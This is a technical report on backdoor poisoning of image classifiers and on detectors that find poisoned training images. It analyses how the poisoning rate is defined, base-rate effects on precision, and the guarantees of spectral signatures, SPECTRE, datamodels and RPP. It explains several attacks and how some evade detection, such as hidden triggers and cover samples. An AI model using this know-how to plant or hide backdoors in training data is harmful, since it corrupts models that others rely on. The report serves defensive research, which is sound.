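# Detecting poisoned training images as a defence against backdoor attacks, and the effect of the poisoning rate

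## How backdoor poisoning works and what "poisoning rate" means

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds altered or mislabelled images to the training data. The trained model then behaves normally on ordinary images. When an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model assigns it to a class the attacker chose, called the target class. A poisoned sample is a training image whose content, label or both the attacker changed to plant the backdoor.

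Some defences search the training set for poisoned samples and remove them before the final model is trained. How well the search works depends a good deal on how much of the data is poisoned. Papers report this amount as a "poisoning rate", but they do not all use the same denominator, which causes confusion.

### BadNets, step by step

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that most later work takes as its starting point. The attacker picks a fraction p of the training images at random, copies them, stamps the trigger on each copy, gives each copy the label the attacker wants, and adds the copies to the training set. The network is then trained on this set, with its architecture unchanged. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner worked as the trigger. Across all 90 combinations of true digit and false label,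 the backdoored networks failed to give the false label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits, and their error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

For their street-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of U.S. traffic signs in three broad classes (stop, speed limit, warning). One of the triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored model classified stop signs with this trigger as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

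A defender who only checks accuracy on clean validation images will therefore not notice the backdoor. But the backdoor does leave a trace inside the network. In the traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Many detectors look for this trace in an image's representation, the vector of neuron activations that a layer produces for it. They search for training images whose vectors are unusual for their labelled class.

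In this early work's digit experiments, a larger share of backdoored images made the attack more reliable but also raised the error on clean digits. The attack worked with a share of 10%. So even without a detector, an attacker faces a trade-off in choosing how much to poison.

### The attacks that recur

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning the poisoned images carry a wrong label. Anyone who opens the file and sees a stop sign labelled "speed limit" has a fair chance of catching the error. Much of the later work on attacks has focused on making the trigger, the label or the combination of the two less conspicuous.

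The blended attack spreads the trigger over the whole picture. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) computes each poisoned image as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is an ordinary image, k is a pattern such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, and α sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker can keep α small in the training images to avoid detection, then raise it at test time to make the attack more reliable.

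*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp of the whole image as its trigger instead of an added pattern. To make the warp, Nguyen and Tran shifted the points of a coarse 4 × 4 grid by small random amounts and interpolated those shifts smoothly over the full image. In their experiments, 10% of the training images received this warp and the target label. Another 20% received a randomly disturbed version of the warp and kept their correct labels, so that the model would learn to respond only to the exact warp. People trying to tell altered images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time with WaNet and less than 8% of the time with each of four earlier attacks.

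In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images come from the target class and keep their correct labels. The attacker adds a trigger and often also degrades the image, for instance with adversarial perturbations, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions. The degradation makes the usual features of the class harder to learn from, so the model relies on the trigger instead.

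The hidden-trigger attack keeps the visible trigger out of the training set and uses it only at test time. The attacker takes images of the target class and makes small changes to their pixels until a network's representation of each one is close to its representation of a triggered image from another class. The altered images still look like they match their labels.

In a source-specific attack, the trigger works only on images from one class, the source class. For example, a sticker might make the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign but have no effect on a yield sign. TaCT (targeted contamination attack) does this by adding the trigger to source-class images, which get the target label, and to images from other classes, which keep their correct labels. The second group, called cover samples, trains the model not to respond to the trigger alone. Cover samples also make detection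 harder, because the trigger now appears on correctly labelled images too. WaNet's disturbed warps have a similar effect, but they carry a variant of the trigger.

### What the defender has to work with

BadNets and WaNet both originally assumed that the attacker trains the model and hands it over finished. The defender never sees the training data and so cannot filter it, which is why Nguyen and Tran set training-time defences aside. Detecting poisoned samples applies to a different situation, closer to the one Chen and colleagues had in mind, where the attacker contributes some images and controls nothing else. Their attacker did not know the model's architecture or the rest of the training data. Studies of detectors usually take the BadNets patch or the WaNet warp and plant it in a fixed dataset that the defender then receives.

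The defender therefore has every training image and its label. Usually the defender also trains a model on the suspect data, including any poisoned images. The detector then uses the model's representations, its loss on each image during training, or its predictions on altered copies of an image. Some methods also need a small set of images verified as clean. Abbasi and colleagues list limited access to such a set among the practical constraints on defences, along with computing budget and attackers who adapt.

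A defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class, the amount of poison, or whether the training set contains any poison at all. Some detectors take one of these as an input. For example, a method that removes the most suspicious 1.5 × r of the images, where r is the true poisoning rate, uses information in an experiment that no real defender would have.

### GTSRB and ILSVRC2012

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) suits the study of backdoors because a misread road sign is the standard example of the harm. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe building it from about 10 hours of video that they recorded from a car. It contains 51,840 images in 43 classes, including 12,630 test images. The usual training set has 39,209 images, and its classes vary widely in size. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) reports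 about 200 images in the small classes and over 2,000 in the large ones.

GTSRB training sets differ between sources. Nguyen and Tran list 39,252 training images. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) uses 34,799 for training and 4,410 for validation, which add up to the usual 39,209, and then fills every class up to 10,000 with augmented copies. A copy on Hugging Face has only 26,640, probably because it lacks the test images from an earlier online competition. According to Institut für Neuroinformatik's website, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, the final training set combined that competition's training and test data, and the test set had roughly 12,500 images, about the number missing. A 1% poisoning rate means 392 images in the full version and 266 in the smaller one. Balancing the classes first, as the 2021 paper did, matters more than these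 differences in size, because GTSRB is unusual in having small classes and balancing makes all classes the same size.

GTSRB images also come in tracks of 30, each showing one physical sign as the car approaches it. A class with 200 images therefore contains only about seven different signs. A detector that looks for suspiciously tight groups of images within a class will find several in GTSRB even if no images are poisoned.

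ILSVRC2012 is the 2012 edition of the ImageNet challenge and the dataset most people mean when they say "ImageNet". According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), it has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. Training on the full set takes a lot of compute, so backdoor studies often use a small subset of the classes. A manual check of 1,500 test images found 5 labelling errors. If the training labels are about as accurate, roughly 4,000 of them are wrong by accident. An attacker who poisons 0.1% of the training set adds about 1,300 more, so a method that detects poisoned images by looking for wrong labels would find about three accidental errors for every poisoned image.

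### Four things to divide by

The poisoning rate most commonly means the number of poisoned images divided by the total number of training images, including the poisoned ones. The term "global poisoning rate" distinguishes this definition from others.

Some attacks add poisoned copies to an untouched dataset, so it is natural to express their poisoning rate as a fraction of the genuine images. BadNets does this with p, which can be as high as 1. The equivalent global rate is p / (1 + p), so a p of 10% is a global rate of 9.1%, and a p of 100% is a global rate of 50%. The difference is small enough to ignore at low rates but matters at high ones. Nguyen and Tran describe BadNets as replacing clean images with poisoned ones, in which case p is already the global rate.

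Dividing by the number of images in the target class changes the poisoning rate much more. NIST, the U.S. standards institute, released *image-classification-aug2020* (2020), a collection of 1,104 classifiers of synthetic traffic signs, for research on backdoored models. Its poisoning rates are the percentage of the target class's images that are poisoned, and they range from 1% to 50%. This report calls that percentage the class share, which is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of all images with the target class's label, both genuine and poisoned. Whether a class share of 50% is really much more poisoning than the 1% or 10% in other papers depends on how many classes there are.

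Suppose there are K equally large classes, the global rate is r, and the attacker takes all the poisoned images from outside the target class. Out of N images, rN are poisoned and N/K are genuine members of the target class. Hence

class share = rK / (1 + rK).

CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has 10 classes with 5,000 training images each. At a global poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker adds 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 genuine ones in the target class, so about 9% of that class is poisoned. ILSVRC2012 has 1,000 classes with about 1,280 genuine images each. The same 1% rate adds about 12,800 poisoned images to the target class, which makes it about 91% poisoned. In GTSRB, class sizes vary, so the share depends on which class the attacker targets. A 1% rate gives 392 poisoned images, which make up 16% of a class with 2,000 genuine images and 66% of a class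 with 200.

| Dataset and target class | Genuine images in target class | Class share at 0.1% global rate | Class share at 1% | Class share at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| GTSRB, large class | 2,000 | 2% | 16% | 66% |
| GTSRB, small class | 200 | 16% | 66% | 95% |
| ILSVRC2012, subset of 100 classes | about 1,280 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| ILSVRC2012, all classes | about 1,280 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

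In a dataset with K classes, half of the target class is poisoned when the global poisoning rate r is 1/K. This rate is 10% for CIFAR-10, 1% for a 100-class subset of ILSVRC2012 and 0.1% for the full set. Above it, genuine images are the minority in the target class, so a detector that treats the minority as suspicious starts from the wrong assumption.

This is why a 1% poisoning rate on ImageNet means almost nothing without the number of classes. An experiment with ten classes resembles CIFAR-10 at 1%, but with all thousand, the poisoned images far outnumber the clean images in the target class, and it is not obvious why a real attacker would want that.

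The face-recognition experiment by Chen and colleagues shows the effect in the other direction. They reported that around 50 poisoned samples, in a training set of around 600,000, gave an attack that worked more than 90% of the time. The global poisoning rate was only 0.008%, but the dataset covered 1,283 people with about 470 images each, so 50 images are roughly a tenth of an average class. Chen and colleagues also evened out the classes by drawing 90 images per person in every pass through the data. With such resampling, the model's exposure to the poison depends on the poison's share of its class and hardly at all on the other 1,282 people.

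The last way to calculate the poisoning rate is as a fraction of the source class, which suits attacks like TaCT. Relabelling half of the images in one GTSRB source class can mean 100 images (0.26% of the training set) or 1,000 (2.6%), depending on the class. The size of the target class also matters, since 1,000 poisoned images added to 200 genuine ones have a class share of 83%.

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images are genuine members of the target class. At a global rate of 1% in CIFAR-10, the attacker alters 500 of the class's 5,000 images, or 10%, whereas 500 images relabelled from other classes would make up about 9% of the enlarged class. The attacker also cannot alter more images than the class contains. With a single target class, this limits the global rate to 10% in CIFAR-10, about 0.5% for a small GTSRB class, and about 0.1% in the full ILSVRC2012.

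None of these counts include cover samples, which are altered images with correct labels. In WaNet's training scheme, the attacker alters 30% of the images, but the poisoning rate is 10% because the other 20% are cover samples. Anyone evaluating a detector still has to decide how to count the cover samples it flags. Counting them as false alarms makes the detector look worse than counting them as correct detections.

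### Measuring a detector, and the base-rate problem

Most detectors score each training image by how suspicious it is and flag those that score above some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of poisoned images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of clean images that it flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged images that are poisoned.

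AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures detection without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean image, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it can overstate how well a detector works. For example, a detector that ranks 90% of the poisoned samples above every clean image and scatters the other 10% at random among the clean ones has an AUROC of 0.95. At an FPR of 2%, it still misses nearly a tenth of the poisoned samples, which is about 490 images in CIFAR-10 at a 10% global rate.

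Two further measures describe the trained model rather than the detector. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Papers also differ in how they calculate ASR. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues averages over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class, so a CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor would have an ASR of around 10%. Chen and colleagues counted a success only if the model gave the target label a probability above 0.85, so their 90% is harder to reach than the same figure in other papers.

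TPR and FPR each have a single group as their divisor, the poisoned samples for one and the clean images for the other, so the proportion between the groups does not enter into them. Precision mixes the groups. With r again for the global rate,

precision = r·TPR / (r·TPR + (1 − r)·FPR).

A detector's precision depends on the poisoning rate, even when its TPR and FPR stay the same. In a training set of 50,000 images with a global poisoning rate of 1%, a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 2% finds 495 of the 500 poisoned images. It also flags 990 of the 49,500 clean images, so only a third of the images it flags are poisoned. At a global rate of 10%, it finds 4,950 of 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flags 900 of 45,000 clean ones, which raises precision to 85%. At 0.1%, precision falls below 5%, and on a dataset with no poison the same detector would discard 1,000 clean images.

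| Global rate | Poisoned samples | Found | Missed | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | about 49 or 50 | 0 or 1 | 999 | 5% |
| 1% | 500 | 495 | 5 | 990 | 33% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 900 | 85% |

A paper that reports only precision, or a score based on it such as F1, can therefore make a detector appear to improve as the poisoning rate rises, even when the detector has not changed. Identifying a real change requires comparing TPR and FPR, or AUROC, across several poisoning rates.

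The defender is arguably worse off at a 10% poisoning rate despite the better precision, because 50 poisoned samples stay in the training set instead of 5, and a few dozen can be enough for the model to learn the backdoor. When classes differ in size, an average FPR can also hide large losses in the small ones. Two per cent of the clean images in GTSRB is nearly 800, more than its three smallest classes combined. This loss is probably tolerable if it is spread evenly over the 43 classes, but if the false positives are concentrated in the rare signs, the cleaned dataset may no longer contain enough of them to learn from.

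## Theory: when poisoned images stand out from the rest of their class

How well a detector can pick out poisoned images by their representations depends on how differently the network represents them from clean images and on what share of the class they make up. A model with two groups of images, one clean and one poisoned, isolates the effect of this share.

### Two groups in one class

Let p be the class share, and let d be the difference between the mean representation vectors of the clean and poisoned images in the target class. The mean of the whole class lies on the line between these two means, at a distance of p|d| from the clean mean and (1 − p)|d| from the poisoned mean, so it is closer to the mean of the larger group.

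A covariance matrix records how far a set of vectors spreads in each direction. If we measure spread from the class mean instead of each group's own mean, the clean group gains an extra p²ddᵀ and the poisoned group gains an extra (1 − p)²ddᵀ. Weighting these by group size gives

(1 − p)·p²ddᵀ + p·(1 − p)²ddᵀ = p(1 − p)ddᵀ.

So the covariance of the class is the weighted average of the two groups' own covariances, plus p(1 − p)ddᵀ. The extra term adds variance only along d. A detector can use that variance to find the direction of d, then score each image by its squared distance from the class mean in that direction. A group's average score is its own variance in that direction, plus (1 − p)²|d|² for poisoned images or p²|d|² for clean ones. The table gives these quantities as multiples of |d|².

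| Class share p | Variance added along d | Squared distance, poisoned | Squared distance, clean | Poisoned divided by clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.903 | 0.003 | 361 |
| 33% | 0.221 | 0.449 | 0.109 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.012 |

When poisoned images make up 5% of the class, they lie far out along d but add little variance there. Clean images also vary in pose, lighting and background, and if they vary more in some other direction, the detector will pick that direction and the ratio of 361 will be of no use. At 33%, the poison adds over four times as much variance, so d is easier to find, but the poisoned images stand out much less along it. At 50%, the two groups are equally far out. At 90%, the clean images are farther out, so a detector that removes the most distant images removes clean ones.

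The gap between the two average scores is ((1 − p)² − p²)|d|², or (1 − 2p)|d|². It falls steadily as the poisoned share of the class, p, rises, and it changes sign at p = 1/2. In CIFAR-10, global poisoning rates of 5% and 10% give class shares of 33% and 50%. No plausible attack on CIFAR-10 produces a class share of 90%, but a global rate of 0.9% is enough to do so in the full ILSVRC2012.

This geometry does not identify which group is poisoned. A class that is 90% poisoned looks the same as one that is 10% poisoned with the two groups swapped, so even a detector that splits the class perfectly has to assume that the smaller group is the poisoned one.

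### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a detector on this geometry. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, compute the representation of every image with that label, using a late layer of the network, and subtract the class mean.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred vectors vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred vector per row.
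4. Score each image by the square of its centred vector's component along v.
5. Remove the 1.5ε images with the highest scores from each class, where ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned images.
6. Retrain the network from scratch on what is left.

The method needs a trained network's representations, because the trigger's signal was too weak to detect when Tran and colleagues ran the method directly on the pixels. Their explanation is that training amplifies whatever helps predict the label, and the trigger predicts the label of poisoned images very well.

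They also state a lemma on when the ranking should work. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If p is below one half and |d|² ≥ 6σ²/p, then some threshold on the score has fewer than a fraction p of the clean images above it and fewer than a fraction p of the poisoned images below it.

By this formula, detection gets easier all the way up to a share of one half, which cannot be right if the two groups tie there. The mismatch comes from a slip in the proof, which loses a factor of 1 − 2p when it bounds how far the poisoned images lie from the class mean. A small example shows that the slip matters. Put equal numbers of clean images at −1 and 1 on a line, put equal numbers of poisoned images at 2.7 and 4.7, and let the share be 45%. The condition holds, but the class mean is about 1.67, so the clean images at −1 are farther from it than the poisoned images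 at 2.7. No threshold meets the lemma's promise. Restoring the factor changes the condition to

|d|² ≥ 6σ²/(p(1 − 2p)²).

| Class share p | Required distance, as published | Required distance, with the factor restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.5σ | 25.0σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ | 12.2σ |
| 17% | 6.0σ | 9.0σ |
| 33% | 4.3σ | 12.5σ |
| 45% | 3.7σ | 36.5σ |

These are worst-case distances for groups of any shape, and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, so the method can succeed with less separation. The trend in the last column is more informative than its values. The condition is easiest to meet at a share of one sixth, which is a global rate of 2% in CIFAR-10, and is harder to meet at lower and higher shares. The guarantee also weakens as p grows, since at 33% it allows nearly a third of the clean images to score above the threshold.

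The lemma describes infinitely large groups. The version for finite datasets requires p to be below one quarter. It also requires a minimum number of images in the class, which grows with the number of neurons in the layer divided by p. A GTSRB class with 200 images, represented by a layer with several hundred neurons, probably has far too few.

The defender also has to supply ε. If it is too low, poisoned images stay in the data even when the ranking is perfect. Even with the right ε, the algorithm can discard many clean images, because the defender doesn't know the target class and 1.5ε images are removed from every class. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, that means 7,500 removals, at least 7,000 of them clean. In the full ILSVRC2012 at a global poisoning rate of 0.1%, 1.5ε is about 1,900, more than any clean class contains, so the algorithm as written would delete every class except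 the target. On such data, an implementation has to cap the removals or make them a fraction of each class.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with a single pixel or a small X or L shape as the trigger. They added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class, or about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. Across the 18 combinations of classes and triggers that they list for their main network, the method missed 116 of 4,500 poisoned images at the lower rate and 19 of 9,000 at the higher one. Nearly half of the 116 came from one attack, in which the network had learned the backdoor poorly and misclassified only 74% of triggered images. This suggests that more poison also increases d, because the network learns the trigger better. The two-group model leaves out this effect.

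The clean images already varied a lot. For the bird class, the top singular value was 1,194 without poison and 1,613 after the attacker added mislabelled planes. For cats, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884 with mislabelled cars. Tran and colleagues also repeated the attack on a more varied class, "pets", which merged cats and dogs, and the method found every poisoned image. Poisoned images made up less than 10% of the class in all of these tests, so the results don't cover the tie at one half. The small classes of GTSRB and the many classes of ILSVRC2012 need separate experiments.

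### SPECTRE: measuring the clean variation first

Spectral signatures can fail when the clean images vary more in some other direction than the whole class, including the poison, varies along d. Suppose the clean images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because of lighting, and of 1 along d. With |d| = 12 and p = 5%, the poison raises the variance along d from 1 to 7.8. The variance in the lighting direction is 100, so the top singular vector points in that direction instead of along d.

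Whitening solves this by rescaling the vectors so that the clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. Lighting then has a variance of 1 and d still has 7.8, so d becomes the top direction. But whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, and the defender has only the mixed class. Whitening with the covariance of the mixed class would give d a variance of 1 too, so it would no longer stand out.

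SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues published in 2021, therefore uses robust covariance estimation. A robust estimator limits the influence of a small fraction of extreme points, so its estimate is close to the covariance of the majority. Whitening with that estimate makes variation that the majority does not explain stand out. The method still requires most of the images to be clean. When poisoned images make up most of the class, the estimate reflects their covariance instead, and the clean images become the outliers. This reversal has been measured and is discussed again in the comparison of detectors.

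Results with SPECTRE outside its original experiments are uneven. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied it to distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. Even when given the target class, SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean images on the house-number dataset SVHN but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on STL10 never exceeded 50%. Distilled datasets are unusual and may be hard for a method that has to estimate a covariance matrix, so SPECTRE probably works better on ordinary training sets than these results suggest.

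### Attacks that keep the groups together

Whitening rescales d, but it cannot help if d is close to zero, which can happen even when the attacker does not aim for it. The hidden-trigger attack moves the representations of altered target-class images towards those of triggered images from another class, which might be expected to separate them from clean images in the target class.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against its own attack, with 100 poisoned images among 800 in the target class. The defence was given the target class to search and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of source and target class, none of the 135 was poisoned, and in the best pair the defence caught almost half of the poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17. The paper's explanation is that the poisoned images were poorly separated from the rest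 of the target class. The worse-than-chance results suggest that the poisoned images were more typical of the class than the clean ones, at least along the direction the method used.

Cover samples can have a similar effect, because they give the network less reason to represent every triggered image in the same distinctive way.

### Is the trigger just another feature?

Some attacks produce no outliers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature.

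In one supporting example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat images in ImageNet. The labels stayed correct and the pictures were at least somewhat realistic, yet a model trained on them became more likely to predict "cat" whenever an image from another class contained a hat. A detector has no obvious reason to flag these training images. The other examples involve no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture makes a model more likely to predict "tennis ball", and earlier work had found that deer antlers have the same effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10. By most definitions these are backdoors, even though the training set contains no poisoned images.

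The examples show that "poisoned" describes where an image came from, which the image itself may not reveal. They don't prove that detection is hopeless in practice. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption that an attacker can target. Methods like spectral signatures assume that poisoned and clean images separate in a network's representation, and later attacks deliberately break that assumption. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones. A clean-label attack can violate the second of these assumptions.

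Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains cat ears". To define its strength, let g(k) be the model's average margin on images that have the feature, when exactly k other images with the feature are in the training set. The margin is the model's raw score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. The strength at k is

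s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more training image with the feature.

This assumption is attractive because it is linked to the attack's success. If some other feature were stronger than the trigger, the attacker could have used that feature as a better trigger. A successful backdoor must also be strong at some number k of poisoned images, since g is low with no poisoned images and high with all of them. But the formal assumption concerns the strength at one particular k, the number of poisoned images in a random subset of the training data, and the trigger may not be strong there.

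### Finding the strongest feature with datamodels

Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels to estimate strength without knowing the trigger. A datamodel is a linear model that predicts a network's margin on one image from which images the network was trained on. Each training image has a weight, which measures how much including it raises or lowers that margin. To fit the weights, they train many networks on random subsets of the data and record the margins. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 small networks per experiment, usually each on half of the data.

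The weights form a table W, with one row and one column for every training image. If a group of images shares a strong feature, its members raise one another's margins more than other images do. The detector searches for the group of a given size whose members raise one another's margins the most. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the set of poisoned images if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the linear predictions are accurate enough.

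The proof applies only to the exact best group of the correct size. A defender doesn't know that size, and finding the exact best group is computationally intractable in general. In practice, the detector runs a greedy search 1,000 times for each of ten sizes between 10 and 5,120, and gives high scores to images that keep appearing in the results. The defender then removes the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrains, but neither step has a guarantee.

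The eight CIFAR-10 tests used poison ratios from 1.5% to 10%. The table shows the AUROC of the detector's scores, then the ASR without a defence and after retraining on data filtered by each method.

| Attack | Poison ratio | AUROC, datamodels | ASR, no defence | ASR, spectral signatures | ASR, SPECTRE | ASR, datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 1.5% | 0.943 | 87.9% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.8% |
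| Dirty-label, first trigger | 5% | 0.923 | 96.4% | 95.4% | not reported | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 1.5% | 0.744 | 50.5% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 5% | 0.802 | 99.2% | 95.9% | not reported | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, adversarial | 1.5% | 0.934 | 15.7% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, adversarial | 5% | 0.932 | 58.6% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, plain | 5% | 0.911 | 26.1% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 3.6% |
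| Clean-label, plain | 10% | 0.955 | 50.6% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 3.4% |

The datamodel defence brought the ASR below 4% in every test. Another method, inverse self-paced learning, brought it to 0.8% or less in the first six tests, but only to 9.9% and 26.1% in the last two. The datamodel defence also lowered clean accuracy by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, which is unsurprising because it discards at least a tenth of the data.

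Spectral signatures did worse at a poisoning rate of 5% than at 1.5% with both dirty-label triggers. At these rates, poisoned images make up about 33% and 13% of the target class in CIFAR-10, so the result fits the two-group model, in which the gap shrinks as this share grows. But it is weak evidence for the model, because more missed images would raise the ASR even if the ranking stayed equally good.

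If a clean-label poisoning ratio of 10% meant a tenth of the whole training set, all 5,000 images of the target class would carry the trigger and the model would have no clean examples of that class. Its clean accuracy was still about 87%, so the clean-label ratios may be percentages of the target class alone.

The second test in the table shows how a high poisoning rate can break the assumption. When each subset held half of the training data, a typical subset contained about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough for the network to learn the trigger, so one more example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues checked the trigger's estimated strength against the true list of poisoned images, and the AUROC was only 0.609. When they shrank the subsets to 30% of the data, each contained about 750 poisoned images and the AUROC rose to 0.993. The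 result in the table uses the smaller subsets. A real defender would not have known to make this change, because both the check and the plot that explained the failure require knowing which images are poisoned. The second trigger caused no such trouble at the same 5% ratio, so there is no fixed rate at which the assumption fails.

Training 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 data-centre GPUs, at 40 seconds per network. That is feasible for a small network on CIFAR-10, but a full ILSVRC2012 model takes far longer to train.

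### RPP: testing each image by itself

Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP) detects poisoned images without comparing them to others in their class. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *RPP* that a trigger is built to be robust, so a little random noise should change the model's prediction less on a poisoned image than on a clean one.

The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. The defender then adds Gaussian noise to each image three times, records the largest change in any class probability each time, and averages the three values to get the image's score. A low score is suspicious. The threshold is roughly the 5th percentile of the scores for a small set of verified clean images, 100 in most of the experiments. This calculation does not use the class share, so the ranking need not reverse at one half.

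One of the method's two guarantees limits the false positive rate (FPR). If a clean image and the n verified images come from the same distribution, the chance of flagging the clean image is at most α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the chosen error rate. With α = 5% and n = 100, the limit is about 6%.

The measured FPR often exceeded this limit. With BadNets triggers, it ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.6% to 24.6% on a ten-class subset of ILSVRC2012. The limit holds on average over possible sets of verified images, so some variation is normal, but the theory predicts a standard deviation of only about 2.3 percentage points for n = 100. The likelier explanation is that the verified images and the training images came from different distributions. When Lin and colleagues gave the verified set the same class proportions as the training data, the FPR on CIFAR-10 fell to between 3.0%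 and 12.4%. Some of the remaining excess may arise because the preliminary model was trained on the images under inspection but not on the verified ones.

The other guarantee is the "certified" part, and it concerns the size of the trigger, measured as the Euclidean length of the change to the pixels. Lin and colleagues state that RPP is certain to detect a poisoned image if this length is at least

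R = σ(Φ⁻¹(a − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(b)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The model gives the triggered image a probability a of belonging to the target class, and b is an upper limit on the chance that the model assigns the image to that class with noise but no trigger. The triggered image's score is at most ζ, which in practice is set to the detection threshold. The theorem also assumes that noise lowers the target-class probability of triggered images, which held for at least 99.6% of them in tests on CIFAR-10.

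The proof does not establish this claim. It shows that if a poisoned image has a score of at most ζ, then its trigger must be at least R long. The guarantee requires the converse, that a long trigger produces a low score. The proof does imply that RPP misses triggers shorter than R, because noise makes an image with such a short trigger hard to distinguish from the same image without one, so the prediction changes a lot and the score is high. A longer trigger may or may not be caught. The detection rates that Lin and colleagues report under "certification" are therefore best read as ordinary experimental results.

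Those results are good on balanced data but weaker on imbalanced data. To create imbalance, the experimenters kept one class of CIFAR-10 at full size and shrank the other nine by a factor ρ. The attacker relabelled images from the small classes as belonging to the large class. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR.

| Imbalance ρ | RPP, BadNets | RPP, blended | RPP, WaNet | Spectral signatures, BadNets |
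|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 98.5% / 5.9% | 98.8% / 6.1% | 93.7% / 6.5% | 93.1% / 5.6% |
| 2 | 96.7% / 3.2% | 89.5% / 9.3% | 90.6% / 8.8% | 55.6% / 1.2% |
| 10 | 96.7% / 3.2% | 85.2% / 10.4% | 87.5% / 11.7% | 35.2% / 7.3% |
| 100 | 100.0% / 9.2% | 79.9% / 16.3% | 70.3% / 24.9% | 29.7% / 5.3% |
| 200 | 83.3% / 14.3% | 75.5% / 19.8% | 56.8% / 23.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the collapse of methods like spectral signatures to their reliance on statistics of whole classes, which large classes dominate. A smaller poisoned share of the target class could explain part of the collapse more simply. At a global poisoning rate of 0.3%, which they use in several tests, balanced CIFAR-10 has 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class. At ρ = 100 the whole training set has only 5,450 images, so the same rate gives 16 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, or 0.3%. That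 share is far below the 5% row of the two-group table, where the signal was already weak.

The low base rate of poisoned images also limits RPP's precision. With 16 poisoned images and an FPR of 9.2%, RPP would flag about 500 clean images, so its precision would be around 3% even if it detected every poisoned image.

RPP also depends on the preliminary model having learned the backdoor. Training that model for 100 epochs instead of 20 raised RPP's TPR from 88.1% to 98.5% on balanced data, and from 72.2% to 84.3% at ρ = 200.

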